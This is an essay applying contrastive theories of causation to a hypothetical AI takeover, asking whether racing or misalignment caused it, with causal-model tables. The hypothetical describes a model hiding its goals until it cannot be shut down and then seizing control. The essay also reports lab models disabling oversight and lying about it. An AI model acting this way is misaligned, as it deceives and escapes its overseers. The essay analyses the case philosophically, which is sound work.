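# Contrastive causation and blame for an AI takeover: racing or misalignment

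## The takeover story and the two questions about its cause

Contrastive causation is the philosophical idea that causes and effects are always relative to alternatives, so a full causal claim has the form "this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another". The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Christopher Hitchcock are among its main defenders. The idea bears on a disagreement about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Some writers think the danger is that competition could push companies or governments to release AI systems before anyone has made them safe. Others think it is that the systems could turn out to have goals nobody wanted. A single disaster could easily involve both. People would then ask which one caused it, and their answers would shape whom they blamed and what they tried to fix.

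### The case

Suppose several companies are building AI models of about the same ability. One of them has built a new model, but its safety staff want another six months to test it. Rivals seem to be weeks away from releasing something comparable. The company releases the model at once and gives it wide access to computers, money and other firms' systems. The model has goals its makers never intended. It behaves well while people can still switch it off. When they no longer can, it takes control from humans permanently.

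An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. This differs from ordinary unreliability. A chatbot that invents a court case for a legal brief has made an error, but the error is no sign of a hidden aim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, a misaligned system might, for example, give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing its goals. Researchers have already elicited simple versions of this behavior in the laboratory. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also regularly recognize test prompts as tests, so a misaligned model could plausibly pass whatever tests its developer had time to run.

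A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The report discusses such outcomes as a form of loss of control and lists three requirements: capabilities great enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In the story, the propensity comes from misalignment and the opportunity from haste. The capability is also present, but hardly anyone would call it the cause, which is a little odd. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some find it implausible, but the causal puzzle does not depend on its likelihood.

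Competitive pressure is the incentive to deploy early because rivals, whether companies or states, may deploy first. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, others rush out their own releases and often cut short the safety evaluations they had planned. As an example of pressure between states, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a US commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but the incentive to deploy early requires only the belief that a rival is close.

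*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation for why the fear of a catastrophe would not hold a developer back: the catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever deployed, so it does not affect the decision. A simple calculation illustrates this. Let V be the prize for deploying first, p the chance that the model brings on a catastrophe, and D the loss that everyone then suffers. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD. Waiting while a rival deploys an equally risky model is worth −pD, because the developer gets no prize and still faces the loss. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, which does not depend on D. Without rivals, waiting avoids the loss altogether, so the developer does better to wait if D is large enough.

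The first stipulation about the story is therefore reasonable. Without competitive pressure, the company would have held the same misaligned model back, tested it, or released it only under tight limits, and no takeover would have followed. This history is *cautious deployment*. The second stipulation is that if the model had had the goals its makers intended, the company would have released it just as fast, and again no takeover would have followed. This history is *aligned deployment*.

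Real cases would be more complicated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all encourage it. A company with unlimited time might still miss a well-hidden goal. The stipulations set these doubts aside to isolate the causal question.

### The but-for test

An obvious way to test whether a factor caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, which asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the most important explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis made the same idea central to his theory.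 On his account, if two events both happened, and the second would not have happened without the first, then the first is a cause of the second.

Both factors in the takeover pass the test. There would have been no takeover if deployment had been cautious, as it would have been without the competitive pressure, or if the deployed model had been aligned. The model's capability, the supply of electricity and the founding of the company also pass, so the test produces a long list of factors with no ranking.

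We also cannot attribute, say, sixty per cent of the takeover to the race and forty per cent to the misalignment. Removing either one would prevent the whole takeover, so by this way of counting each accounts for all of it.

A stricter test, which requires a cause to make its effect more likely, does not separate the takeover's two factors either. Peter Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a crossroads. Had he not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the crossroads at another moment and missed the lorry. The speeding is a but-for factor, yet nobody would say that it caused the crash, because, Lipton argues, it did not make an accident any more likely. The test is sensible, but hurried release and unintended goals both pass it, since each makes a takeover more likely.

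### Calling one factor "the cause"

In ordinary talk, people usually call one but-for factor the cause and treat the others as mere conditions, which philosophers call causal selection. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré illustrated it with a famine in India. A peasant may identify the drought as the cause, while the World Food Authority may identify the government's failure to build up reserves and regard the drought as a mere condition. As Lipton reports their explanation, each picks out what is abnormal from their own point of view. The peasant takes the government's policy for granted, while the Authority compares India with other countries. Lipton is not persuaded, because the drought and the missing reserves would each help to explain the famine even if both were the norm.

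A forest fire makes the same point more starkly. Lightning strikes, the forest burns, and the rangers name the lightning. They would deny that oxygen caused the fire, although there would have been no fire without it. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, on the other hand, oxygen would be the natural thing to name. Hilary Putnam left the forest as it was and changed the observers. In his essay *Why there isn't a ready-made world*, visitors from Venus see a forest fire on Earth, and one of them announces that he knows the cause: "the atmosphere of the darned planet is saturated with oxygen". Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, sets the Venusians beside the rangers to show that the very same sentence about oxygen can be acceptable in one conversation and unacceptable in the other. (What Venusians would really say remains untested, as Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*,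 concede, for lack of suitable subjects.)

The facts in the laboratory differ from those in the forest, but the peasant and the Authority are explaining the same famine, and the rangers and the Venusians the same fire. As with the famine, people could agree about everything that happened in the takeover and still name different causes.

John Stuart Mill thought that such choices had no scientific basis. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he considers a person who eats a certain dish and dies of it. People would call the dish the cause, but the death also depended on the person's constitution, their state of health and perhaps the air, and for Mill the real cause is the whole set of conditions. He complained of the "capricious manner" in which people choose one condition as the cause. Often they choose whichever came last, though he saw that they follow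 no rule consistently. That rule would not help with the takeover, because the release came last and both the pressure and the misalignment were already present. Sometimes the choice serves a purpose. When a chairman's casting vote carries a measure, people who want to stress his personal responsibility call him the cause of all that follows, even though his vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour.

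Mill's closest example to the takeover is an army that is surprised because its sentinel was off his post. Mill says the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy and was only the lack of something that would have prevented the surprise. Competitive pressure contributed to the takeover in much the same way, by removing the months of testing that would have stopped the model. Mill's definition counts negative conditions as part of the cause along with positive ones, so it does not support ranking misalignment above the race on the grounds that misalignment produced the takeover and the race merely failed to prevent it.

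Lewis was less severe about the habit and set it aside. He wrote that people may select the abnormal causes, or those under human control, or those they think good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about, and added, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He wanted to know what makes something one of the causes at all. His analysis counts both the race and the misalignment as causes and doesn't rank them.

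"Capricious" is probably too strong, though. Bebb and Beebee review many experiments in which people's selections follow a pattern. In a well-known one, Knobe and Fraser told 18 students about a receptionist who ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant had each taken one. The department's rules allowed assistants to take pens but told professors to buy their own. On average, the students agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. Eighteen people is a tiny sample, but many later studies have also found that people tend to select whatever broke a norm. This tendency explains the pen case better than the takeover, where the company broke a norm by rushing and the model departed from the way it was supposed to work.

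### Two questions

The question "What caused the takeover?" leaves something out, namely what the speaker thinks might have happened instead. There are at least two ways to fill it in:

- Why did a takeover happen rather than a cautious deployment?
- Why did a takeover happen rather than an aligned deployment?

The alternative named after "rather than" is the *outcome contrast*. With cautious deployment as the contrast, the natural answer seems to be "because of the race". The model is misaligned in both histories, so replying "because it was misaligned" would sound like telling the rangers about oxygen. With aligned deployment as the contrast, the natural answer is "because the model was misaligned". The company is in the same hurry in both histories, and the hurry does no harm when the model is aligned. So far this is only an impression about which answers sound right, which Schaffer's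 and Hitchcock's theories turn into a rule.

People seldom say which contrast they have in mind. A regulator who compares careful companies with careless ones is probably thinking of a cautious deployment, while an engineer who compares training methods is probably thinking of an aligned model. Each could answer their own question well and believe that the other had missed the point.

### Why the choice matters

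Whom people blame tends to depend on which factor they select as the cause. If they name the race, attention turns to the executives who decided on the release date, and then to the rivals and governments that made waiting look like a disadvantage. This may even help the company, which can plead that anyone in its position would have done the same. If people name the misalignment, attention turns to those who trained the model and to their methods, and the plea is more likely to be that nobody knew how to do better. Courts are less ready than people in everyday talk to let one cause displace another, and a defendant does not escape liability merely by pointing to a second cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable in full.

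The same issue arises in policy before any disaster has happened. Bebb and Beebee quote Hitchcock's suggestion that people identify causes largely to find useful places to intervene. Those who worry about the race want to slow it. Rendall and colleagues, for example, urge the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a contest with China. Those who worry about misalignment want better ways to give AI systems the intended goals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that even aligning every frontier system would by itself remove only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI and would leave others, such as catastrophic misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that weaker race dynamics should lower many risks at once.

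These are good reasons to care about the race, but they concern the whole range of AI risks and do not show that the race was *the* cause of any particular takeover. In the story, by stipulation, either remedy would have been enough. A government's choice between them should have depended on their cost, their feasibility and what else each would have prevented. A government that treated misalignment as *the* cause might spend everything on alignment research and do nothing about the race, even though a few months' delay would have prevented the same takeover.

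## How a contrast picks out a cause

The two questions about the takeover seemed to have different right answers, although the facts behind them were the same. Why-questions often work like this. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, used the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) lists several questions these words could express. Someone might want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. Hunger might explain why he did not throw the apple away, but it would not explain why he passed over the other fruit. On van Fraassen's view, a why-question concerns a fact together with a *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that did not come true.

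In speech, stressing a word can express the same contrast as "rather than". The philosopher Fred Dretske noticed this in causal claims, and Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, borrows his example of Susan, who was arrested for stealing a bicycle. People might agree that Susan's *stealing* the bicycle caused her arrest but deny that her stealing the *bicycle* did, even though there was only one theft. Stress on "stealing" brings to mind other ways of getting the bicycle, such as buying it, which would not have led to her arrest. Stress on "bicycle" brings to mind other things she might have stolen, and she would presumably have been arrested for stealing those too.

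Research on emphasis in causal claims and on why-questions developed almost separately. Hitchcock (1996) gave a single account of both in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, within a probabilistic theory of causation.

A contrast can also make a question easier to answer. Peter Lipton once went to see the play *Jumpers*. His taste for contemporary plays does not explain why he went out that evening, but it does explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. Gijsbers thinks this is because "rather than *Candide*" lets the person answering assume that Lipton went to one of the two. The same explanation would work for someone who hated the theatre, and hated old plays most, though it would not explain why he went at all. So when people name a contrast, they also settle which facts they will take for granted.

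### Mackie's causal field

J. L. Mackie used the term *causal field* for what people take for granted when they ask about causes. In the passage that Schaffer quotes, Mackie says that someone who asks "What caused this explosion?" is asking roughly what made the difference between this case and the other cases, within a certain range, in which there was no explosion. "Both causes and effects are seen as differences within a field," Mackie wrote.

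For example, a workshop stores solvent all year and explodes one Tuesday. If the field is the workshop's ordinary days, the solvent cannot have made the difference, because it was there every day, but a spark could have. If the field is the whole street, where every workshop throws off sparks but only this one keeps solvent, the solvent becomes the natural answer, even though the events on Tuesday are the same.

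The idea is attractive but imprecise. To answer Mackie's expanded question, we look for a difference between a workshop that explodes and one that doesn't. There are always many such differences, so we need a rule for which ones count.

### Lipton's difference condition

According to Lipton's *Making a Difference*, to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In his example, Smith has contracted paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones has not. Here P is Smith's getting paresis, Q is Jones's getting it, and the history of not-Q is Jones's medical history. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the contrast, though it is still a cause of his paresis.

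Lipton modelled this on Mill's method of difference, the logic of a controlled experiment. An experimenter compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and infers that the one relevant difference between them is a cause. Lipton uses the same comparison to explain an effect whose causes are already known.

The rule also distinguishes two causes of the Indian famine. The drought explains why there was a famine that year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. The lack of food reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought but had stored food. Any history contains indefinitely many absences like this lack of reserves. In *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, Lavelle and Botterill (2013) argue that a small amendment to Lipton's condition helps explain why only some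 absences belong in an explanation.

David Lewis had proposed a different rule, under which we explain why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened. His example was his own decision to visit Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it explains the choice. His wish to be among friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton's rule excludes it because the Oxford invitation is now its counterpart.

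Lipton argues that we need a contrast because it is hopelessly vague to ask only what would have been different without the famine. Perhaps the rains would have come, or perhaps the government would have filled its granaries. Comparing the country with other drought-stricken countries removes the vagueness, because it holds fixed the drought and everything else the countries share, including similarities the person asking doesn't know about.

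Lipton also gives the everyday example of a car belching black smoke. Suppose God or an evil genius gave the owner a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes listed would also be causes of the car running at all, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Lipton admits that his rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer without a corresponding rise to compare it with. The takeover has the same problem because it happens only once, and the alternatives, a cautious deployment and an aligned one, never happen.

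Comparing the company with a rival that held its model back would change the question. Gijsbers argues that "Why Smith rather than Jones?" is two questions, one about each man, which we answer by applying the same generalisation twice. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" is a single question about alternative outcomes of one case, and so is "Why did a takeover happen rather than a cautious deployment?" To answer it, we need some way to judge what would have happened if events had gone differently.

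### Hitchcock and the choice of alternative

Hitchcock came to contrasts through probability. Smoking causes lung cancer, but plenty of smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. Many philosophers therefore hold that a cause must make its effect more likely, which the driver's earlier speeding did not do. In symbols, C causes E if, with other relevant factors held fixed, P(E | C) > P(E | not-C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The problem is that "not-C" may cover several ways for the cause to be absent.

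In Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, the example is a drug trial that he takes from Paul Humphreys. Ten patients receive a placebo, ten a moderate dose and ten a strong dose. Their chances of recovery are:

- 0.2 with the placebo
- 0.4 with the moderate dose
- 0.9 with the strong dose

The moderate dose should count as a cause of recovery, since it doubles a patient's chance of recovering from 0.2 on the placebo to 0.4. But "not a moderate dose" covers both the placebo and the strong dose. With equal numbers in those two groups, the chance of recovery without a moderate dose is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, which is 0.55. Since 0.4 is less than 0.55, the simple rule implies that the moderate dose *prevents* recovery. With more than five placebos for every two strong doses, the same rule implies that it causes recovery. That is absurd, since whether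 a drug works should depend on its chemistry and the patient's body, not on how many other people got which pill.

Humphreys's solution was to compare every level of a factor with a neutral one, such as the placebo. Hitchcock replies that some factors, such as blood pressure, have no neutral level. A reading of 180/120 is dangerously high. If zero is the neutral level, then 180/120 promotes survival, because nobody survives with no blood pressure. If the healthiest reading, 120/80, is neutral, then 180/120 correctly counts as harmful, but 120/80 has no effect on survival. If the average is neutral, the effect of a person's blood pressure depends on everybody else's.

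He therefore adapts an idea from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin and stops looking for one correct comparison. C causes E *relative to an alternative C\** if P(E | C) > P(E | C\*). The moderate dose causes recovery relative to the placebo, but it makes recovery less likely relative to the strong dose. Both claims are true, and a doctor whose patient cannot afford the strong dose will care about the comparison with the placebo.

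Hitchcock then identifies the full causal relevance of the drug with the curve that gives the chance of recovery at each dose. A claim that one dose rather than another causes recovery compares two points on that curve. For blood pressure, the chance of survival peaks at 120/80 and falls on either side, so there is no natural way to divide readings into those that cause survival and those that prevent it. Competitive pressure is also a matter of degree. Intense pressure might make a takeover much more likely than it would be under no pressure, but hardly more likely than under strong pressure.

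Context usually determines which alternative a speaker means, but once the alternative is fixed, whether the cause makes the effect more probable is an objective question. Hitchcock illustrates this with a golfer who slices her shot badly, only for the ball to bounce off a tree and into the hole. The slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging, but not relative to hitting the ball squarely. With the second alternative in mind, people say that the ball went in *despite* the slice. On Hitchcock's view, both remarks can be true even though they seem to contradict each other.

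### Schaffer's four-place relation

Hitchcock contrasts the cause with an alternative, van Fraassen contrasts the outcome with one, and Schaffer does both. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, trace Schaffer's theory through two of his papers, from 2005 and 2010. Schaffer holds that causation relates four things, while the usual view is that it relates two, a cause and an effect. In his formula, C rather than C\* causes E rather than E\*, where C and E are what actually happened, C\* is the cause contrast and E\* is the outcome contrast.

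We can check such a claim with the contrast test. Roughly, C rather than C\* caused E rather than E\* if E\* would have happened had C\* happened. It resembles the but-for test, except that it replaces "if C had not happened" with a definite alternative. Schaffer thinks people supply an alternative even when none is stated. When asked to imagine that John had not kissed Mary, one listener may picture a handshake and another may picture John kissing somebody else.

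A railway switch, which he takes from Hitchcock, shows how the test works. The switch has three settings. *Broken* sends the train down a broken track to disaster, *local* sends it slowly to the station, and *express* sends it there swiftly. Somebody sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Since local is the actual setting, the cause contrast is either broken or express. Since the actual outcome is a slow arrival, the outcome contrast is either a derailment or a swift arrival. That makes four claims:

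| Local rather than... | caused a slow arrival rather than... | With the other setting, the train would have... | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | a derailment | derailed | True |
| broken | a swift arrival | derailed | False |
| express | a swift arrival | arrived swiftly | True |
| express | a derailment | arrived swiftly | False |

Choosing the local track over the broken one saved the passengers' lives but did not slow them down, because the broken track would not have got them there any faster. Choosing local over express slowed them down but did not save them, because they would have been safe on the express track too. We test each claim by setting the switch to the other track in the comparison and checking whether the outcome changes as claimed.

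Passengers could disagree about whether "Setting the switch to local caused the passengers to arrive at the station" is true. One who had feared a derailment would probably say yes, while one who had been expecting the express would say no, since the train was going to arrive anyway. The claim does not specify the contrasts, and on Schaffer's theory people fill them in differently.

The same pattern occurs in cases that don't involve switch settings. Suppose John kissed Mary, and someone wonders whether he had the courage. The alternative to kissing her is waving goodnight, and the alternative to being bold is being timid. Being bold rather than timid caused John to kiss Mary rather than wave, because a timid John would have waved. Now suppose everyone knows he is bold and wonders why he kissed Mary rather than Billy. His boldness doesn't explain that, because a timid John would not have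 kissed Billy instead. They want to know what sets Mary apart, such as her sense of humour. As with the takeover, one event has two outcome contrasts, each with a different cause.

Schaffer's 2005 version allows a set of alternatives on each side of the causal claim, which can cause problems when the alternatives to the cause lead to different outcomes. Weber and De Bal describe guinea pigs whose colour depends on a pair of genes. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and animals with bb are white. If a guinea pig has BB, then having BB rather than bb caused it to be black rather than white, but having BB rather than Bb did not, since it would have been black either way. *Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott 2008) holds that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where all the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the outcome contrast or none of them is. Bb and bb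 lead to different colours, so on this view there is no definite answer to whether having BB rather than either of the others caused the animal to be black rather than white, until someone narrows the contrast.

### How many contrasts?

Philosophers who accept contrasts disagree about how many a causal claim needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) associates a contrast for the cause with Hitchcock, a contrast for the outcome with van Fraassen's work, and contrasts for both with Schaffer. Schaffer himself lists a fourth version, so there are four options:

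- **For the cause only:** C rather than C\* causes E.
- **For the outcome only:** C causes E rather than E\*.
- **For both:** C rather than C\* causes E rather than E\*.
- **For every event in the model:** C causes E, given a range of alternatives for each event under consideration, including any that come between C and E.

The train example is a good argument for naming both a cause contrast and an outcome contrast. Suppose we name only the cause contrast. Schaffer points out that people would accept that local rather than express caused the passengers' slow arrival, but reject that it caused their arrival. Yet these are the same event, since the passengers arrived only once. If we name only the outcome contrast, we can say "Local caused the passengers to arrive slowly rather than derail", which is true if the switch would otherwise have been set to broken, but false if it would otherwise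 have been set to express.

Giving every event a contrast is useful when causes work through a chain. In the takeover, competitive pressure leads to an early release, which leads to the disaster. We may need to specify the alternative to the early release, such as one month of testing or six, before we can trace the effect of the pressure. This version resembles causal modeling, in which researchers represent each event by a variable with a range of possible values and write equations for how the variables depend on one another. Schaffer accepts either two contrasts or the full set, provided that the cause and the outcome each have one.

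Other philosophers think we find causes by asking what would have happened if a part of a system had followed its *default*, meaning its normal or expected behaviour. Schaffer thinks his cases don't require defaults. His contrasts need not be normal. For example, a derailment can serve as an outcome contrast even though trains don't normally derail.

He also argues that any useful notion of cause would need contrasts, regardless of how people talk. One of his reasons is James Woodward's point that intervening on a cause means changing it from its present state to a particular other state, and the result depends on which state that is. For example, anyone who wants to avert a takeover by reducing competitive pressure needs to know what level to reduce it to.

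### Why some factors are mere conditions

Schaffer's explanation of causal selection follows from this. He argues that a factor counts as a mere condition when no one is considering an alternative to it. The forest rangers take oxygen for granted and want to know what ignited it. They aren't considering a forest without oxygen, so they have nothing to contrast oxygen with. The visitors from Venus do consider such a forest. They take lightning for granted and want to know what there was for it to ignite.

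The rangers and the Venusians could both accept the full claim that the presence rather than the absence of oxygen caused a fire rather than no fire. On Schaffer's account, this is what the Venusian means by saying that oxygen caused the fire. When a ranger hears the same words, no such contrast is available, and Schaffer thinks it is unclear what the words would then mean. The train example raises a different problem. Someone who denies that choosing the local over the express got the passengers to the station has the express in mind and can see that it would also have got them there. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, but the rangers have not considered its absence.

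Schaffer credits this explanation to Mackie and considers it the only plausible one available. It doesn't explain why people think of some alternatives and not others. Norms are probably part of the reason. In the experiment with the missing pens, people can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule and buying his own, but they have no reason to imagine the assistant acting differently.

Hitchcock (2003) defends contrasts, but in *Of Humean Bondage* he sides with Lewis on selection. He counts all such factors as genuine causes and holds that context and interests determine which one people call "the" cause.

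Mill complained that people choose the cause capriciously. Schaffer thinks only the choice of contrasts is capricious. Once the contrasts are fixed, anyone who knows what would have happened under each alternative can work out what counts as the cause.

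## Applying the contrast test to racing and misalignment

To apply the contrast test to the takeover, we need to know what would have happened if the pressure had been low, and what would have happened if the model had been aligned. Both answers follow from the story, but they are easier to see if we write the story as a set of equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, causal modeling with such equations is currently the most popular way to connect causation with claims about what would have happened.

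### The case as a causal model

The causal model has four variables, and each can be 1 or 0:

- P is 1 if competitive pressure is high and 0 if it is low.
- M is 1 if the AI model is misaligned and 0 if it is aligned.
- R is 1 if the company rushes the release and 0 if it goes slowly.
- T is 1 if a takeover follows and 0 if none does.

Two equations connect them:

- R = P, because the company rushes the release when the pressure is high and not otherwise.
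- T = M × R, because a takeover follows only if the company rushes out a misaligned model. M × R is 1 only when M and R are both 1.

Neither equation has P or M on its left-hand side, so we can change either the pressure or the model's goals without changing the other. This is a substantial assumption, because a race might leave less time to train the model well, in which case lowering the pressure could also change the goals.

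With two settings for the pressure and two for the goals, there are four possible histories:

| Pressure | Model | Release | Takeover? | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Misaligned | Rushed | Yes | The takeover (what actually happened) |
| Low | Misaligned | Slow | No | Cautious deployment |
| High | Aligned | Rushed | No | Aligned deployment |
| Low | Aligned | Slow | No | An aligned model released slowly |

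Schaffer thinks that once we have chosen the variables and the values they can take, there is a right set of equations, because what would lead to what is an objective matter. He also warns that leaving events out of a causal model to keep it manageable is risky. These equations leave out the AI model's capability, the rivals' plans and the advice of the safety staff. Capability, for example, is the same in all four histories in the table, so we would have to add a variable for it to ask whether it caused the takeover.

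### The four verdicts

Take the claim that high rather than low pressure caused a takeover rather than a cautious deployment. The test goes as follows:

1. Start with what actually happened, so that P = 1 and M = 1.
2. Change P to 0 and leave M alone.
3. Since R = P, R is now 0, and the company releases the model slowly.
4. Since T = M × R, T is now 1 × 0 = 0, and there is no takeover.
5. Find the matching history. A misaligned model, a slow release and no takeover make a cautious deployment.

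That is the outcome contrast in the claim, so the claim is true. The same steps give the other three verdicts:

| Cause and its contrast | Outcome contrast | What would have happened instead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rather than low pressure | Cautious deployment | Cautious deployment | True |
| High rather than low pressure | Aligned deployment | Cautious deployment | False |
| Misaligned rather than aligned | Cautious deployment | Aligned deployment | False |
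| Misaligned rather than aligned | Aligned deployment | Aligned deployment | True |

Lowering the racing pressure on the company would not change the model's goals, so the deployed model would still be misaligned. If the model were aligned instead, the company would still deploy it in a hurry.

The two false verdicts are easy to misread because a contrastive claim can be false for different reasons. Sometimes the effect would have happened anyway. In an example Schaffer borrows, the tennis player John McEnroe's being tense rather than calm causes him to serve awkwardly rather than gracefully, but it does not cause him to serve rather than stand still, since he was going to serve in any case. The takeover, by contrast, would not have happened under low pressure, but the result would have been a cautious deployment, not an aligned one. If the company announced that the race had not caused a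 takeover rather than an aligned deployment, its statement would be true but would mislead almost everyone.

A good answer can also mention both factors. Suppose someone asks why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, and hears that the company was racing to release a misaligned model. The misalignment did not make the difference here, but mentioning it may do no harm. Gijsbers argues that irrelevant information spoils an explanation only when it suggests an irrelevant contrast. "It dissolved because it was hexed salt" is a bad explanation if it suggests that ordinary salt would not have dissolved, but a good one for a sorcerer's apprentice who thought he had put silicon dioxide in the water. Likewise, the word "misaligned" is harmless as long as nobody concludes that aligning the model would have made the company more cautious.

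### Comparing whole histories

The two questions about the takeover, as people would normally ask them, contrast an outcome (the takeover) with something a company does (a deployment). Gijsbers points out that it would be strange to ask why Adam ate the apple rather than wearing a red sweater, unless for some reason he could not do both. A company could likewise deploy a model cautiously, in the ordinary sense, and still suffer a takeover. Cautious deployment and takeover exclude each other here because "cautious deployment" stands for a whole history, including what the company did and what resulted.

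Written out in full, the questions are:

- Why did the company rush out a misaligned model, which then took over, rather than hold the same model back, test it or release it under tight limits, with no takeover?
- Why did the company rush out a misaligned model, which then took over, rather than rush out an aligned one, with no takeover?

These are clumsy, but they make it obvious that a contrast with a cautious deployment holds the misaligned model fixed, while a contrast with deploying an aligned model holds the hurry fixed.

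We could avoid the lopsidedness more simply by comparing acts with acts or outcomes with outcomes, but that would change the question. If we compare acts, we ask why the company rushed the release rather than taking its time, and the answer is the pressure. Misalignment is not part of the answer, because R does not depend on M. If we compare outcomes, we ask why there was a takeover rather than no takeover.

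### The coarse contrast

"No takeover" covers three of the four histories. Two of them are the cautious deployment that would have resulted from lower pressure and the aligned deployment that would have resulted from aligning the model. So high rather than low pressure caused a takeover rather than no takeover, and so did misalignment rather than alignment. Both factors pass the contrast test, as they did the but-for test.

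The contrast test selects neither racing nor misalignment when the contrast is simply "no takeover". It selects one of them only when we specify a particular way of avoiding the takeover.

Neither factor passes the test alone if someone asks why there was a takeover rather than a slow release of an aligned model. This is a natural question, since it amounts to asking why the company did not do everything properly. Lowering the pressure would have left the model misaligned, and aligning the model would have left the release rushed, so only changing both would have led to a slow release of an aligned model. The test can therefore pick out the race, the misalignment, each of them separately, or only the two together, depending on the outcome contrast.

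We can answer the coarse question, "Why was there a takeover rather than none?", but the answer has to be longer than people might like. Some philosophers doubt that it is a proper question. Sober argues in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that asking why something is true rather than its negation often fails to pick out a definite question. But he makes an exception for claims about existence, such as why there are some tigers rather than none, and the question about the takeover looks a lot like that one. It also avoids the vagueness that Lipton found in the bare question about the famine, because the table lists only three alternatives.

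Gijsbers explains that when we have more possibilities to rule out, more information becomes relevant, but a complete explanation becomes harder to give. Suppose someone says that the takeover happened because the model was misaligned. A critic can reply that a misaligned model would have done no harm if the company had held it back. If someone blames the race, the critic can reply that a rushed release would have done no harm if the model had been aligned. Each factor passes the contrast test, but ruling out all three alternatives takes both. Passing the test with a coarse contrast shows that a factor made a difference to whether there was a takeover, but not that it explains the takeover by itself.

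### Is the result circular?

An obvious objection is that the choice of contrast settles the answer in advance. When we ask why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, we compare two cases in which the company has the same misaligned model. In the cautious deployment, the company handles that model with care, as it would under low competitive pressure. Because the model is misaligned in both cases, misalignment can't explain the difference between them, so it is unsurprising that the answer is the race.

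We can make the complaint more precise with a proposal of Hitchcock's, which Gijsbers (2017) describes in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*. To explain why Adam ate the apple rather than the banana is to explain why he ate the apple, given that he ate one or the other. If we are given that either the takeover or a cautious deployment happened, we already know that the model was misaligned, because M is 1 in both histories, but we don't know whether the pressure was high. If we are given that either the takeover or an aligned deployment happened, we already know that the pressure was high, but we don't know what the model's goals were. The causal model has two starting points, so each contrast settles one and leaves the other as the only candidate explanation.

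I think most readers would agree that the complaint is mostly right, but a nearly circular result can still be informative. The definition of a cautious deployment does not mention competitive pressure, so it is a separate fact about this company that it would have taken its time if its rivals had not been close. A habitually reckless company would have rushed anyway. Choosing the contrast directs our attention to the release, but we still have to find out why the company rushed it.

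Many respectable explanations have this form. Lipton mentions a particle deflected by a field. Moving in a straight line is just what the particle would have done without the field, but it is still informative to say that the field made it swerve rather than go straight.

The complaint does more damage to the verdict that blames misalignment. Sober holds that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite something that distinguishes them, beyond the fact that one happened and the other did not. The race meets this requirement reasonably well, but misalignment meets it less well, because an aligned deployment is by definition one in which the model has the intended goals. "Because the model was misaligned" therefore comes close to repeating the question. It does imply that the company would have released an aligned model just as fast, and that the speed would then have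 done no harm. But to explain why the goals were wrong, we would have to describe the model's training.

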